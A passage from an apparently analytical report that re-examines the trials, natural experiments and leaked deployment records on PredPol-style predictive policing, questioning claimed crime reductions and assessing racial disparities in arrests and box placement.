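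The feedback loop requires that patrols add records and that later patrols follow those records. It can occur without a strict limit on the number of patrolled areas. In Baltimore, officers could go to any neighbourhood with some predicted risk, yet inequality under the point process grew in all eight settings. The model affects how quickly the loop develops and which neighbourhoods it affects.

The number of officers still matters. If a neighbourhood has 1 percent of the predicted risk, the chance that at least one of 40 officers goes there on a given day is 33 percent. With 400 officers it is 98 percent. A small force therefore gets much less information about low-ranked neighbourhoods, even without a formal cutoff.

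The *FairSense* simulations of She and colleagues do not show how much each factor contributes, because all 105 combinations used the same type of model and 50 boxes. The same paper's study of opioid risk scores compared two types of model, and the choice between them explained 97 percent of the variation in long-run unfairness. This is a reason not to assume that the model is unimportant just because a study held it constant, although the opioid result does not carry over to policing.

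In the policing simulations, the discovery rate outside the boxes affected unfairness most, while the distance over which a patrol had an effect explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in unfairness. Among the best compromises between fairness and the number of incidents discovered, the fairest was only slightly fairer than a middle option but discovered substantially fewer incidents. Moving from the middle option toward more discoveries added only a few and greatly increased unfairness.

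The Baltimore results also depended on how much crime was recorded in areas that officers did not patrol. As residents reported more crime, inequality between neighbourhoods fell more under the point process than under the one-year map. With no reports at all, inequality was slightly lower under the one-year map. An ordinary map that uses data from a long period may therefore be less harmful for offences that residents hardly ever report, such as drug possession.

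## What randomised trials show about crime

The Baltimore simulation assumed that patrols never prevent crime. If they do, people on a heavily patrolled block get some protection as well as extra stops and searches, and a fair assessment has to count both. But a department can also send officers to high-crime places without forecasting software, so the model's benefit is only the additional crime that patrols prevent when they use it instead of an ordinary crime map.

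Whether a trial can isolate that credit depends on what its comparison group did:

| Trial | Method of choosing places | Point process? | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | ETAS model | Yes | Patrolled an analyst's boxes |
| Shreveport, 2012 | Logistic regression | No | Patrolled ordinary hot spots |
| Philadelphia, from 2015 | HunchLab, mainly decision trees | In part | Normal policing |
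| Pittsburgh, 2017–18 | One-year average and neural network | No | Normal policing |
| Indianapolis, 2019 | Point process weighted by harm | Yes | Patrolled boxes from a point process for violent crime |

Only the trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport compared a forecast with ordinary crime analysis. In Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, researchers measured the effect of extra patrols in places a model had picked, so their results combine the effect of the patrols with that of the forecast.

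### The model against the analysts

In Los Angeles, an analyst and the model each drew a map every day, and a random number generator decided which one officers would get for the next 24 hours. Commanders and officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. After dropping days when the analyst was absent, Mohler and colleagues had 510 days across the three divisions, 249 with the model's map and 261 with the analyst's. Because they randomised days and not places, the same officers faced the same local crime problems under both conditions.

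Each map was tested for accuracy on days when officers were not using it. In Kent, officers received neither map, so that part of the trial did not test whether using the maps prevents crime.

| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Model | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The model outperformed the analyst in all three divisions, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. It also saved work, since the Los Angeles analysts each spent one and a half to two hours a day on their maps. The Kent analyst, who worked mainly from the home and work addresses of known prolific offenders, spent three to four hours a day.

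The Los Angeles analysts were a weak benchmark, however. In the Southwest division, the analyst's boxes captured 20 crimes, while choosing the cells with the most crimes in the past seven days would have captured 27. Across the five divisions in the two countries, 8 to 19 percent of the analysts' boxes were in cells that had no crime during the entire experiment.

The model also used a year of records, and the trial paper gives no accuracy figure for a simple count over the same year. In the Baltimore simulation, most of the point process's advantage over a one-month map came from using a longer period of records. This may well explain much of the model's lead in Los Angeles too.

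Before the Pittsburgh trial, the researchers ran the comparison that is missing from Los Angeles. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* compares ten forecasting methods over three years of violent crime, scoring each by how much crime it captures as the marked area grows from nothing to 1 percent of the city. A moving average of past crimes in each cell scored highest, at 1.31. A kernel density map scored 1.06, and a self-exciting point process came last at 0.87. A simple count can therefore beat much more complicated models. The result does not show that PredPol would have come last, because the point process tested smoothed crimes over the map, whereas the Los Angeles formula gives each cell its own background rate and so behaves more like the moving average.

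### The 7.4 percent reduction

The random assignment allows a simple test of whether the model's better accuracy prevented more crime, which is to compare the number of crimes in each division on the two kinds of day. The paper's counts give these averages:

| Crimes per day | Model's map | Analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

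Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower on days when the model was used, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The trial is therefore compatible with a modest benefit from the model, no benefit, or a small disadvantage.

The well-known figure of 7.4 percent comes from a different calculation. Mohler and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

crimes in the division that day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes + random error

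where μ is the division's expected daily crime with no patrol in the boxes, and β is the change in crime for each extra minute. For the model's boxes, β was −9.78 crimes per 10,000 minutes. Officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each of the twenty boxes, which works out at about 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58. The 7.4 percent thus compares average patrols with no patrols in the boxes at all, not the model with the analyst. The paper's projected saving of $17.3 million a year for the LAPD uses the same comparison.

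The trial randomised which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes, which they visited when they had time between calls. On days with more crime, officers had more calls to answer and less time for the boxes, so patrol time would be lower when crime was higher even if patrols deterred nobody.

Crimes that keep officers out of the model's boxes could account for the whole result. Daily time in the boxes had a standard deviation of 430 minutes. If daily crime varies by chance around an average of eight, each additional crime would need to keep officers out of the boxes for only a little over 20 minutes in total to produce the full slope. Taking a single burglary report could easily take that long. Patrol time also rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, and the regression does not adjust for any seasonal change in crime over the same months.

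The estimated effect is also hard to reconcile with the change inside the boxes. In Southwest, the model's boxes contained 4.7 percent of crime when officers did not have the map and 3.9 percent when they did, a fall from 46 crimes to 38 that chance could easily produce. The regression implies about 70 fewer crimes in the division over the same number of days, so nearly nine-tenths of the reduction would have to have come from outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a patrol may refrain from crime for hours, and other research has found that the benefits of patrols spread to nearby streets. But this regression is not enough evidence for such a large effect outside the boxes.

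Busy days should distort the slopes for both maps in a similar way, so comparing the two slopes removes part of the problem:

| Map | Change in crimes per 10,000 minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model | −9.78 | 4.27 |
| Analyst | −4.66 | 5.13 |

The slope for the model is statistically significant and the slope for the analyst is not, but the difference between them is not significant either. The difference is 5.12, with a standard error of √(4.27² + 5.13²), or about 6.7. This gives a z of about 0.8, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. If the two maps were equally effective, a gap at least this large would appear about 44 percent of the time.

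In their 2018 paper on arrests, Brantingham and colleagues estimated crime reductions of 7.4 percent for the model and 3.5 percent for the analyst, but acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the model's reduction was larger. They nevertheless wrote in the introduction that algorithmic methods "double the amount of crime prevented".

The stronger claim also appears in official guidance. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme ratings, rates the Los Angeles programme "Promising" based on this one trial. Its summary wrongly describes the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' maps. A police chief who relied on it would conclude that the trial showed the software improves on existing practice.

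### Shreveport and Indianapolis

The trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, was closer to a direct test of a forecast against ordinary maps, although its forecast did not use a point process. The police department used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event, to predict whether each 400-foot cell would have at least one property crime in the next month. The inputs included past property crime, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the results in 2014.

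The department matched six districts by their crime levels and randomly assigned three to use the forecasts from June to December 2012. The other three also paid officers overtime to target property crime, but sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by an average of 40 crimes per district with the forecasts and 24 without them. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the forecasts' effect could plausibly be anything from about 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more.

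RAND calculated that the trial could reliably detect an effect only if crime fell by about 30 percent in the forecast districts. Officers' overtime on the programme also dropped from 1,144 hours in August to 410 in September, and the monthly meetings to agree on tactics never took place.

Two of the forecast districts, which shared a commander, had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months. But RAND found that crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much at several times in the previous five years, when there was no programme, so the programme may not have caused the difference. Officers in the two forecast districts stopped people for minor violations or suspicious behaviour, questioned them about local burglaries, and searched and arrested those with serious records or outstanding warrants. If these tactics did reduce crime,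 the reduction depended on stopping residents, and the forecast may have contributed little.

The maps did not impress the officers. The predicted hot spots changed little from month to month, and some officers told RAND's observers that they already knew the locations. RAND questioned whether a department needs a predictive model to find hot spots when it has a map of past crimes.

In *The Indianapolis Harmspot Policing Experiment* (2021), Carter, Mohler and colleagues divided 78 Indianapolis patrol beats into two equal groups for 100 days in the summer of 2019. Both groups used a program based on a self-exciting point process. Every three hours, the program marked the three cells with the most expected violent crime in the comparison beats. In the other beats, it marked the three with the highest expected cost to society, counting overdoses, suicide attempts and car crashes as well as crimes.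 A crash counted as $7,864 and a rape as $41,247. Because both groups used a point process, the trial cannot show whether such a model is better than an ordinary map.

Carter and colleagues found no significant deterrent effect in the comparison beats, where the method was closest to the one used in Los Angeles. The estimated cost of harm in a cell there was $50 higher for each visit by an officer, though this could be due to chance. In the harm-weighted beats, the estimated cost was $39 lower per visit, and they conclude that this kind of policing can reduce harm.

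The reported p-value of 0.03 gives weaker support than it seems to, because it applies to the $89 gap between the two groups, and more than half of that gap comes from the apparent increase in the comparison beats. The reported standard errors imply a standard error of roughly $27 for the $39 reduction, so the reduction is not clearly different from zero.

Officers in Indianapolis also decided for themselves when to visit a cell, which raises the same problem as the patrol minutes in Los Angeles. The two groups also patrolled differently. Officers in the harm-weighted beats most often parked a marked car in view to prevent crashes, while those in the comparison beats mostly drove around. In separate tests of four kinds of call to the police, only calls about violent crime fell significantly in the harm-weighted cells, and calls about crashes rose slightly. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a database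 of policing studies from George Mason University, classifies the trial as very rigorous but its effects as mixed.

### Extra patrols in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh

A forecast that does no better than an analyst can still be useful if patrols in the places it marks prevent crime. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested different ways of patrolling such places. It used HunchLab, software that builds its forecast from hundreds of small decision trees and includes some elements of self-exciting point processes. The inputs include past crime, housing, income and the distance to places such as schools and hospitals. The researchers restricted the software in ways that made it less accurate, and they stress that testing it was not their main aim.

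The researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four equal groups. The software marked three 500-foot cells in each district for one eight-hour shift a day. In the first group, officers heard about the cells at roll call and went there when they could. The second group added a marked car that only patrolled the cells, and the third added an unmarked car with plain-clothes officers instead. The fourth group had no access to the software. The experiment ran for three months with forecasts of property crime and another three with forecasts of violent crime.

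Marked cars appeared to reduce property crime, but roll-call announcements and unmarked cars brought no benefit, and none of the methods reduced violent crime. With marked cars, property crime was 31 percent lower than expected in the marked cells and those next to them. This was a difference of about three crimes per district in three months, and it was not statistically significant.

The researchers' papers differ on whether the marked cars affected crime across whole districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues thought the reductions were probably too small to have a district-wide effect. In the later *Was the pope to blame?* (2020), Taylor and Ratcliffe conclude from a graphical analysis that such an effect was likely. Ratcliffe's project page, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2025), reports that weekly property crime was 3 to 8 percent lower in the marked-car districts than in the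 control districts.

The Pittsburgh trial targeted homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half and randomly chose which half would start with extra patrols, then swapped the halves every week for a year. Each week, they gave the police three "chronic" and three "temporary" hot spots in the active half of each zone. They used a one-year moving average to find the chronic ones and a neural network to find the temporary ones, based on short-term rises above a cell's usual level. Neither method is a point-process model. The researchers picked hot spots in the inactive halves in the same way but did not tell the police about them.

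| Violent crimes in hot spots | Without extra patrols | With extra patrols | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | −24% |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | −33% |
| All | 95 | 71 | −25% |

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* reports this reduction as highly significant, but its regression probably overstates the certainty. The regression uses ordinary least squares, which assumes that crime is equally variable everywhere. Almost all of its 361,719 weekly observations of single cells come from places where violent crime is very rare, so hot spots look much more predictable than they are. Based on the variation the paper reports for the hot spots themselves, the fall of 24 crimes has a standard error of about 13 and a p-value of about 0.06. This is still the best evidence in these trials that short patrols at forecast places prevent crime, because the weekly swaps gave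 each zone a good comparison with itself.

The patrols averaged 35 minutes a day in each hot spot, about the same as in Los Angeles. Only foot patrols were associated with less violent crime, but officers chose whether to walk or drive, so this comparison was not randomised.

Patrols of temporary hot spots covered 9.0 percent of the city during the year, compared with 1.8 percent for patrols of chronic ones. The temporary hot spots received almost as many patrols but accounted for only 5 of the 24 prevented crimes. A department that spreads patrols out to share the burden more evenly may therefore prevent fewer crimes.

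The patrols also benefited groups that heavy policing often harms. The patrolled hot spots had 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims, a drop of 40 percent. The researchers estimated the total benefit at $3.4 million and the cost of the patrols at $287,000, but they did not estimate a dollar value for any harm to people the officers stopped or questioned. They also say the results depend on the Pittsburgh police's policy of talking with residents instead of strictly enforcing minor laws.

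Comparing hours of patrol with crimes prevented gives another reason to doubt the Los Angeles regression:

| Estimate | Patrol hours per crime prevented |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles, regression for whole divisions | 17 |
| Los Angeles, inside the Southwest boxes | about 150 |
| Philadelphia, property crime in and beside the cells | about 240 |
| Pittsburgh, violent crime in the hot spots | about 320 |

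These figures are rough and cover different crimes, and the lower three leave out any effect farther away. Even so, the regression's estimate of how productive patrols were is about nine times the estimate based on the change inside the Southwest boxes.

### The evidence from hot spots policing

Research on hot spots policing gives much stronger support for concentrated patrols. Carter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Anthony Braga and colleagues, which found robust evidence that the strategy reduces crime. Little of the crime moved elsewhere, and nearby areas often benefited too. According to Ratcliffe and colleagues, an earlier systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration found that 80 percent of the interventions reported noteworthy reductions. CrimeSolutions rates hot spots policing "Effective", its top rating, for crime overall, and "Promising" for violent, property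 and drug offences separately.

Many of these programmes used far more officers than a PredPol map requires. The Philadelphia experiment, with sixteen hours of foot patrol a day, reduced violent crime, as did similar later programmes in Kansas City and Newark. In Dayton, Ohio, officers walked for only two hours per shift, and researchers found no significant reduction. A department therefore has little reason to expect 31 minutes a day in a box to match the results of all-day patrols.

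The reviews are still relevant to PredPol, because its boxes mostly stayed in the same places, like ordinary hot spots. Taylor and Ratcliffe quote a report by the US National Academies that found the two approaches hard to distinguish. Patrols that follow a point process probably prevent some crime for the same reasons as other hot spots patrols. This is a reason to concentrate patrols, but a department can do that with a free map of last year's crimes instead of a point process.

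### How large a trial would need to be

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Power is a serious problem with small boxes because so few crimes happen in them. The Philadelphia figures imply that about 48 property crimes were expected in and around the cells of the five marked-car districts, and about 33 happened. If the patrols had no effect, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

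If crimes occur independently, a trial with two equal groups needs about

N = 7.84 × (2 − r) / r²

crimes in the comparison group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction of r at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Reduction in crime | Crimes needed in the comparison group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47 |
| 31% | 138 |
| 25% | 220 |
| 10% | 1,490 |
| 3.9% | about 10,100 |

Philadelphia had about a third of the crimes it needed to detect a 31 percent reduction. Pittsburgh had 95, less than half of what it needed to detect a 25 percent reduction. The last row is for the difference in Los Angeles between the model's 7.4 percent reduction and the analysts' 3.5 percent. That trial had about 2,000 crimes in each group, so it would have needed roughly five times as many days to test whether the model prevented that much more crime than the analysts. If the other divisions had similar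 amounts of crime, the LAPD could have done this in about four months by running the trial in all 21 divisions. Real crimes cluster, so the true requirement is probably somewhat higher.

Testing patrols inside the boxes is harder, because crimes accumulate slowly in a few small cells, even in a longer trial. Taylor and Ratcliffe examined four alternative designs for Philadelphia, which has more property crime per resident than Chicago or Los Angeles. Only the design with larger patrol areas had acceptable statistical power. Doubling the width of a box quadruples its area, so more residents would live with the extra patrols. Taylor and Ratcliffe therefore ask how a trial on that scale should account for both the social harms of the patrols and the crimes they prevent.

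## What trials and natural experiments show about arrests and race

Unnecessary arrests are among the easiest to study of the social harms that patrols can cause, because police record the race of the people they arrest. Neil and MacDonald (2022), in *Where Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Policing Come From*, found that a few small census areas had a large share of the arrests in each of six American cities, including Los Angeles. Officers' actions on a small number of blocks can therefore affect the racial disparity in arrests across a whole city.

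### From a box to an arrest

The number of arrests in a box depends on how many hours officers spend there, how many people they stop per hour and what share of those stops end in an arrest. The map directly changes only the hours. In the Los Angeles trial, 31 minutes of patrol a day came to about 16 hours a month. An officer who stops one person every two hours would make about eight stops in that time.

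The map may also make officers more suspicious, as in Ferguson's example of the person standing with a bag. Brantingham and colleagues mention the concern that this could amplify racial bias. If the officer in the example begins to stop one person an hour, he or she makes sixteen stops a month in the box instead of eight, the same increase as if the patrol time had doubled. A department that tracks its cars can measure extra patrol hours, but it would need records of stops to detect extra suspicion, and neither of the two main studies of PredPol and arrests had such records.

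Extra patrol hours can increase arrests without changing their racial shares, so a test of those shares can miss a large increase. Suppose 60 of every 100 people arrested in an area are Black, and extra patrols double all arrests. The Black share is still 60 percent, but for every 100 original arrests there are 60 more of Black people and 40 more of other people. The share rises only if officers also become quicker to stop or arrest Black people in particular.

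### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests for any offence on days when officers had the model's map with those on days when they had the analyst's. Among the Black, Latino and White people arrested across the three divisions, 40.6 percent were Black on the model's days and 41.0 percent on the analyst's days. The racial shares did not differ significantly between the two sets of days (p = 0.70). Total arrests were 7 percent higher on the model's days in Foothill and 5 percent lower in the other two divisions, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

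Inside the boxes, the numbers were much smaller and the differences larger. Each entry below gives arrests in the analyst's boxes and then in the model's. (The model's figures for North Hollywood are scaled up from 70 days to 82, to match the analyst's.)

| Division | Black | Latino | White | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 2 and 9 | 23 and 37 | 8 and 15 | 33 and 61 |
| North Hollywood | 9 and 15 | 19 and 31 | 6 and 11 | 34 and 57 |
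| Southwest | 71 and 158 | 25 and 44 | 6 and 6 | 102 and 208 |

There were 326 arrests in the model's boxes, nearly twice the 169 in the analyst's. Of the 157 additional arrests, 100 were of Black people. The test of racial shares within divisions gave a p-value of 0.40, so the difference in shares could easily be due to chance.

The model's boxes also had more crime, so the researchers divided arrests by reported crimes. In Foothill, there were 8.5 arrests per 100 crimes in the model's boxes and 14.9 in the analyst's, a statistically significant difference. The rates were similar in North Hollywood (5.6 and 7.0) and Southwest (10.7 and 10.3). The researchers concluded that "predictive policing did not result in biased arrests".

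That conclusion is too strong. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a substantial effect as well as with none. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70 percent of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76 percent in the model's. The margin of error for the difference runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The figures for whole divisions are more precise but are a poor guide to the boxes, which had only 3 to 6 percent of all arrests. Southwest's boxes had 106 more arrests on days with the model's map than on days with the analyst's. Even if 106 arrests, all of Black people, were added to the division's total for the analyst's days, the Black share would rise only from 66.4 to 67.6 percent, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

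The trial also compared two sets of patrolled places, one chosen by the model and one by an analyst. If any marked box makes officers more suspicious of Black people, that effect would occur in both sets and largely cancel out in the comparison. The result can therefore help a department decide whether to replace its analyst with the model, but it doesn't show whether people are worse off because their block is marked.

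The doubling of arrests also does not prove that the model's map led to more of them. The model and the analyst marked different places, and the model's places may have had more arrests all along. A better test would compare arrests in the model's cells on days when officers had its map and on days when they didn't. The program drew its map every day, so the trial produced the data for this comparison, but the paper does not report it.

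The crime counts behind the arrest rates are also hard to believe. The paper gives 1,937 crimes in the model's Southwest boxes over 117 days, or about 17 a day. It gives the LAPD's total as about 180,000 a year, or roughly 23 a day for each of the 21 divisions. Twenty boxes covering 1.3 percent of Southwest's land would have had 70 percent as much crime as an average division. Perhaps the researchers counted crimes over a longer period than arrests. If the counts for both maps are too high by the same factor, the comparison between them still holds, but the arrest rates are far too low.

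Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches. They think it improbable that stops increased without a rise in arrests, but the trial could easily have missed such an increase. Suppose officers in Southwest made ten extra stops a day and one in ten led to an arrest. That would add one arrest to a daily total of about 24, a change of 4 percent, and the division's actual 5 percent difference was not significant. (One in ten is a guess, but a reasonable one. The paper states that 1.6 percent of the LAPD's public contacts are arrests, while its own counts imply about 160,000 arrests a year, or 10 percent of contacts.)

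The trial lasted six to eight months in each division, and the map could change every day. A slow effect, such as residents losing trust in the police, would therefore have affected both kinds of day. The researchers limit their conclusion to forecasts of reported burglary and car crime, and say pessimism may be warranted if a system forecasts offences that depend more on officers' discretion.

### A box that officers never saw

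*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a working paper, estimated the effect of marking an area as a PredPol box. It covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol marked 24 boxes per district for each shift and officers went to them between calls.

Until 20 November 2019, the day-shift map forecast assault, robbery, car theft, theft from cars and reports of gunfire. On that day the police added residential and commercial burglary, and from then on officers received only the new boxes. PredPol's program kept running the old forecast in the background, which produced a list of the boxes officers would have received without the change.

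Jabri compared cells on the old list before the change, when officers received that list, with cells on it afterwards. The analysis adjusted for each cell's usual level of crime, its recent crimes, changes over time in the district and whether the cell was also on the new list. Because the program used the same rules throughout, this method comes much closer than the Los Angeles trial to comparing a box with a similar place that is not a box.

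The boxes had about 2.9 fewer serious crimes per 1,000 box-shifts (one box for one shift), compared with an average of 9.3. Serious crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding cells, so offenders do not seem to have simply moved there. A second method, which compared cells just above and just below the cutoff for a box, gave a larger reduction, 5.0. It used a neural network to reconstruct PredPol's scores, which the company had not provided.

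For arrests, Jabri estimated how many there would have been if officers had not received the box, and how much the box changed that number:

| Arrests per 1,000 box-shifts | White: without box | White: change | Black: without box | Black: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violent crime, in the box | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| Serious violent crime, with surrounding cells | 0.94 | −0.64 | 1.95 | +0.47 |
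| Serious property crime, in the box | 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.27 | −0.89 |

For violent crime, the racial gap in arrests widened mainly because police arrested fewer White people. The change in Black arrests for violent crime was not statistically significant, either inside the box or with the surrounding cells included. The difference between the Black and White percentage changes had a p-value of 0.085 inside the box and 0.019 with the surrounding cells. Arrests for property crime appeared to fall for both groups, with no clear difference between them.

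Arrests of Black people for traffic offences increased, though the increase was only marginally significant, while arrests of White and Hispanic people did not change significantly. The difference between Black and White arrests had a p-value of 0.047. Officers have a lot of discretion over traffic stops, and Jabri considers the results consistent with a box making unequal enforcement worse.

Changes in the size of police forces provide similar evidence. Chalfin and colleagues studied 242 large American cities over 38 years. According to Jabri's summary, larger forces made more arrests for low-level offences such as drug possession and fewer for serious crimes, and both effects were larger for Black people. In Jabri's own data, by contrast, violent-crime arrests fell mainly among White people.

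Jabri's estimates depend on very few arrests. Twenty-four boxes take about 42 days to reach 1,000 box-shifts, so a fall of 0.34 arrests per 1,000 box-shifts means roughly one fewer White arrest per district every four months. Only two of the paper's eight comparisons between racial groups have p-values below 0.05, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

The timing is another weakness. Officers received the old list from May to November but not from November to March, so a seasonal change that affected high-risk cells more than others could look like an effect of the boxes. Because the police had no data on where their cars went, Jabri also can't tell whether officers spent more time in the boxes, became more suspicious there, or both.

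The only sign that officers went to the boxes is an increase in reports of gunfire, by about 0.6 per 1,000 box-shifts. PredPol used gunfire reports, among other data, to choose the boxes. If officers or residents report more shots when a patrol is nearby, patrolling a box can raise its future score, which creates a feedback loop even if the system uses no arrest data.

The burden of patrols was also uneven. In just over nine months, 1,924 cells were on the old list at least once. Nearly half of them were on it for fewer than six day shifts, while about 120 were on it for more than 100.

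### Why the two studies can disagree

The results from Los Angeles and from Jabri's city can both be right. Suppose a group of blocks has 20 arrests of Black people and 20 of White people without a box, and 30 and 24 with a box of any kind. A trial that compares two kinds of box would show no difference in arrests for either group, while a comparison of box and no box would show an increase of 50 percent for Black people and 20 percent for White people.

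The studies also grouped arrests differently. Brantingham and colleagues combined arrests for all offences, which in 2012 fell under 520 criminal codes. Jabri separated violent, property and traffic offences, and found that arrests of Black people rose for traffic offences and apparently fell for property crime. A combined total could hide both changes. The forecasts differed too, because the Los Angeles model did not use assaults, robberies or gunfire. This difference may have sent officers to different places with different expectations.

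Jabri's design is better suited than the Los Angeles trial to measuring how a box affects the people in it, but the evidence is too imprecise to establish the size of the racial effect. The Los Angeles trial has the advantage of random assignment, and researchers could still use its data to answer much of Jabri's question by comparing the same cells with and without patrols.

### Arrests in Indianapolis

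The Indianapolis trial used point processes to forecast violent crime in one group of patrol beats and the total cost of harm in the other. Carter and colleagues report that patrols in the harm-weighted cells were associated with more arrests, "though not disproportionate across race and ethnicity". They report a smaller increase for Black people (a ratio of 1.46) than for White people (2.2).

But these ratios compare the effect of a visit in a harm-weighted cell with the effect of a visit in a violent-crime cell. To find the effect of a visit in a harm-weighted cell, one has to combine two of the paper's coefficients, as Carter and colleagues do when they calculate the cost of harm. For arrests, this gives:

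| Change in the arrest rate per officer visit | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent-crime cells | −42% | +4% | +79% |
| Harm-weighted cells | +27% | +51% | −12% |

On this calculation, the increase in the harm-weighted cells was larger for Black people than for White people, although the difference could be due to chance. The gap is clearer in the violent-crime cells, where a visit was associated with fewer arrests of White people and almost no change in arrests of Black people (p ≈ 0.01 for the difference). Jabri's estimates for violent crime show a similar pattern.

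Neither table proves that patrols caused the pattern. Carter and colleagues point out that some Indianapolis officers may have logged a patrol in a cell because they had just made an arrest there. The trial found no significant change in the use of force.

The researchers also surveyed about 1,000 residents by phone before the trial and another 1,000 afterwards. Most agreed that police should use data to predict where crime is likely, but Black respondents were less likely to agree than White or Hispanic respondents. Most respondents thought predictive analytics could lead to racial bias, and most also thought a computer program would be less biased than a human officer. These views did not change significantly during the trial. The survey sampled the whole city, so few respondents probably lived in the small cells that officers were visiting.

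### How officers behave on patrol

The number of arrests also depends on the instructions officers receive. In the Pittsburgh trial, where the policy was to talk with residents, police analysts found four arrests during more than 24,000 hot spot patrols or in the half hour after them. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* cites this as evidence that the patrols did not lead to excessive arrests of minority residents. The count excludes stops that did not end in an arrest. It is also not directly comparable with the Los Angeles figures, which include every arrest in a box, whether or not it was part of a patrol.

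*Can Policing Increase Participation?* (Naftel, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned some neighbourhoods intensive patrols, which led to many stops and arrests, and others patrols that emphasised contact with the community over enforcement. Two departments with identical maps could therefore cause very different amounts of harm, depending on their patrol tactics.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on whether a department can change how officers behave in hot spots. Procedural justice means letting people give their side, making neutral decisions, treating people with respect and showing trustworthy motives. The researchers chose 40 high-crime residential streets in each of three cities, Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly assigned half the streets to officers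 with five days of training in these principles and half to officers with only a half-day course on hot spots policing. The 28 officers patrolled for nine months.

The trained officers made over 60 percent fewer arrests. Ride-along observers, who did not know which officers had been trained, also saw the trained officers behave less disrespectfully. After the trial, residents of their streets were less likely than residents of the other streets to say that police harassed people or used too much force. The result on force is weaker, since it reached the usual significance threshold only with a one-sided test. The two groups of residents did not differ detectably in whether they saw the police as legitimate.

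The trained officers made fewer arrests, and their streets had 14 percent fewer recorded crimes than the other streets. Recording may explain part of this difference, because the count included drug and disorder offences, and officers who make fewer arrests may write fewer reports. Residents' calls about crime, which depend less on officers' decisions, were 9 percent lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. Weisburd and colleagues note, as evidence against the recording explanation, that recorded crime fell more than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group.

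The published results do not break down arrests by race. Both groups of streets also had extra patrols, so the trial cannot show whether hot spots policing by the trained officers increased or reduced arrests of people living on the streets they patrolled.

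## What the records of deployed systems show

Most departments that bought PredPol used it without any trial, and the company did not publish its forecasts. The best evidence about ordinary use comes from forecasts for dozens of police forces that were kept on a PredPol storage site with no password. The news site Gizmodo found them through a link on the LAPD's website, and The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, analysed them in 2021.

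### Where the boxes fell

The files contained 7.8 million forecasts for 70 jurisdictions. The reporters kept only those for the 38 American police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of data. This left 5.9 million forecasts from February 2018 to January 2021, each for a box 500 feet across.

No recent census figures on race existed for areas that small, so the reporters counted the boxes in each census block group, which has an average of 28 blocks and 1,600 residents. In each jurisdiction they took the 5 percent of block groups with the most boxes and the 5 percent with the fewest, and compared their residents with those of the whole jurisdiction.

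| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Same, in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

The clearest pattern is that the boxes tended to miss White neighbourhoods. If the boxes had been placed without regard to race, each group's share would have been above average in about half of the jurisdictions, or 19. The White figure of 8 is far below that, while the Latino figure of 21 is close to it.

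The Markup's best-known figure is that "Black or Latino" residents were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 32 jurisdictions, or 84 percent of those it analyzed. This is less striking if it counts every jurisdiction where either group was over-represented. Chance alone would produce that result in about three-quarters of jurisdictions if over-representation of one group were unrelated to over-representation of the other.

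Income mattered about as much as race. Households earning less than $45,000 were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions, and households earning more than $200,000 in only 8. In the median jurisdiction, a block group's number of boxes had a correlation of −0.26 with its White share and 0.27 with its share of low-income households. Both correlations are weak, so most of the variation between block groups had other causes. The reporters analysed race and income separately, so their results don't show how much of the racial pattern reflects poverty.

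Block groups are much larger than boxes, so they could hide some of the disparity. To check, The Markup used older census data for individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had changed little. In 36 of the 46 mostly White block groups, the boxes fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents. In one mostly White part of Northridge, in Los Angeles, every box was on a block where almost all residents were Latino. These 135 block groups were only 2 percent of the total and may not be typical.

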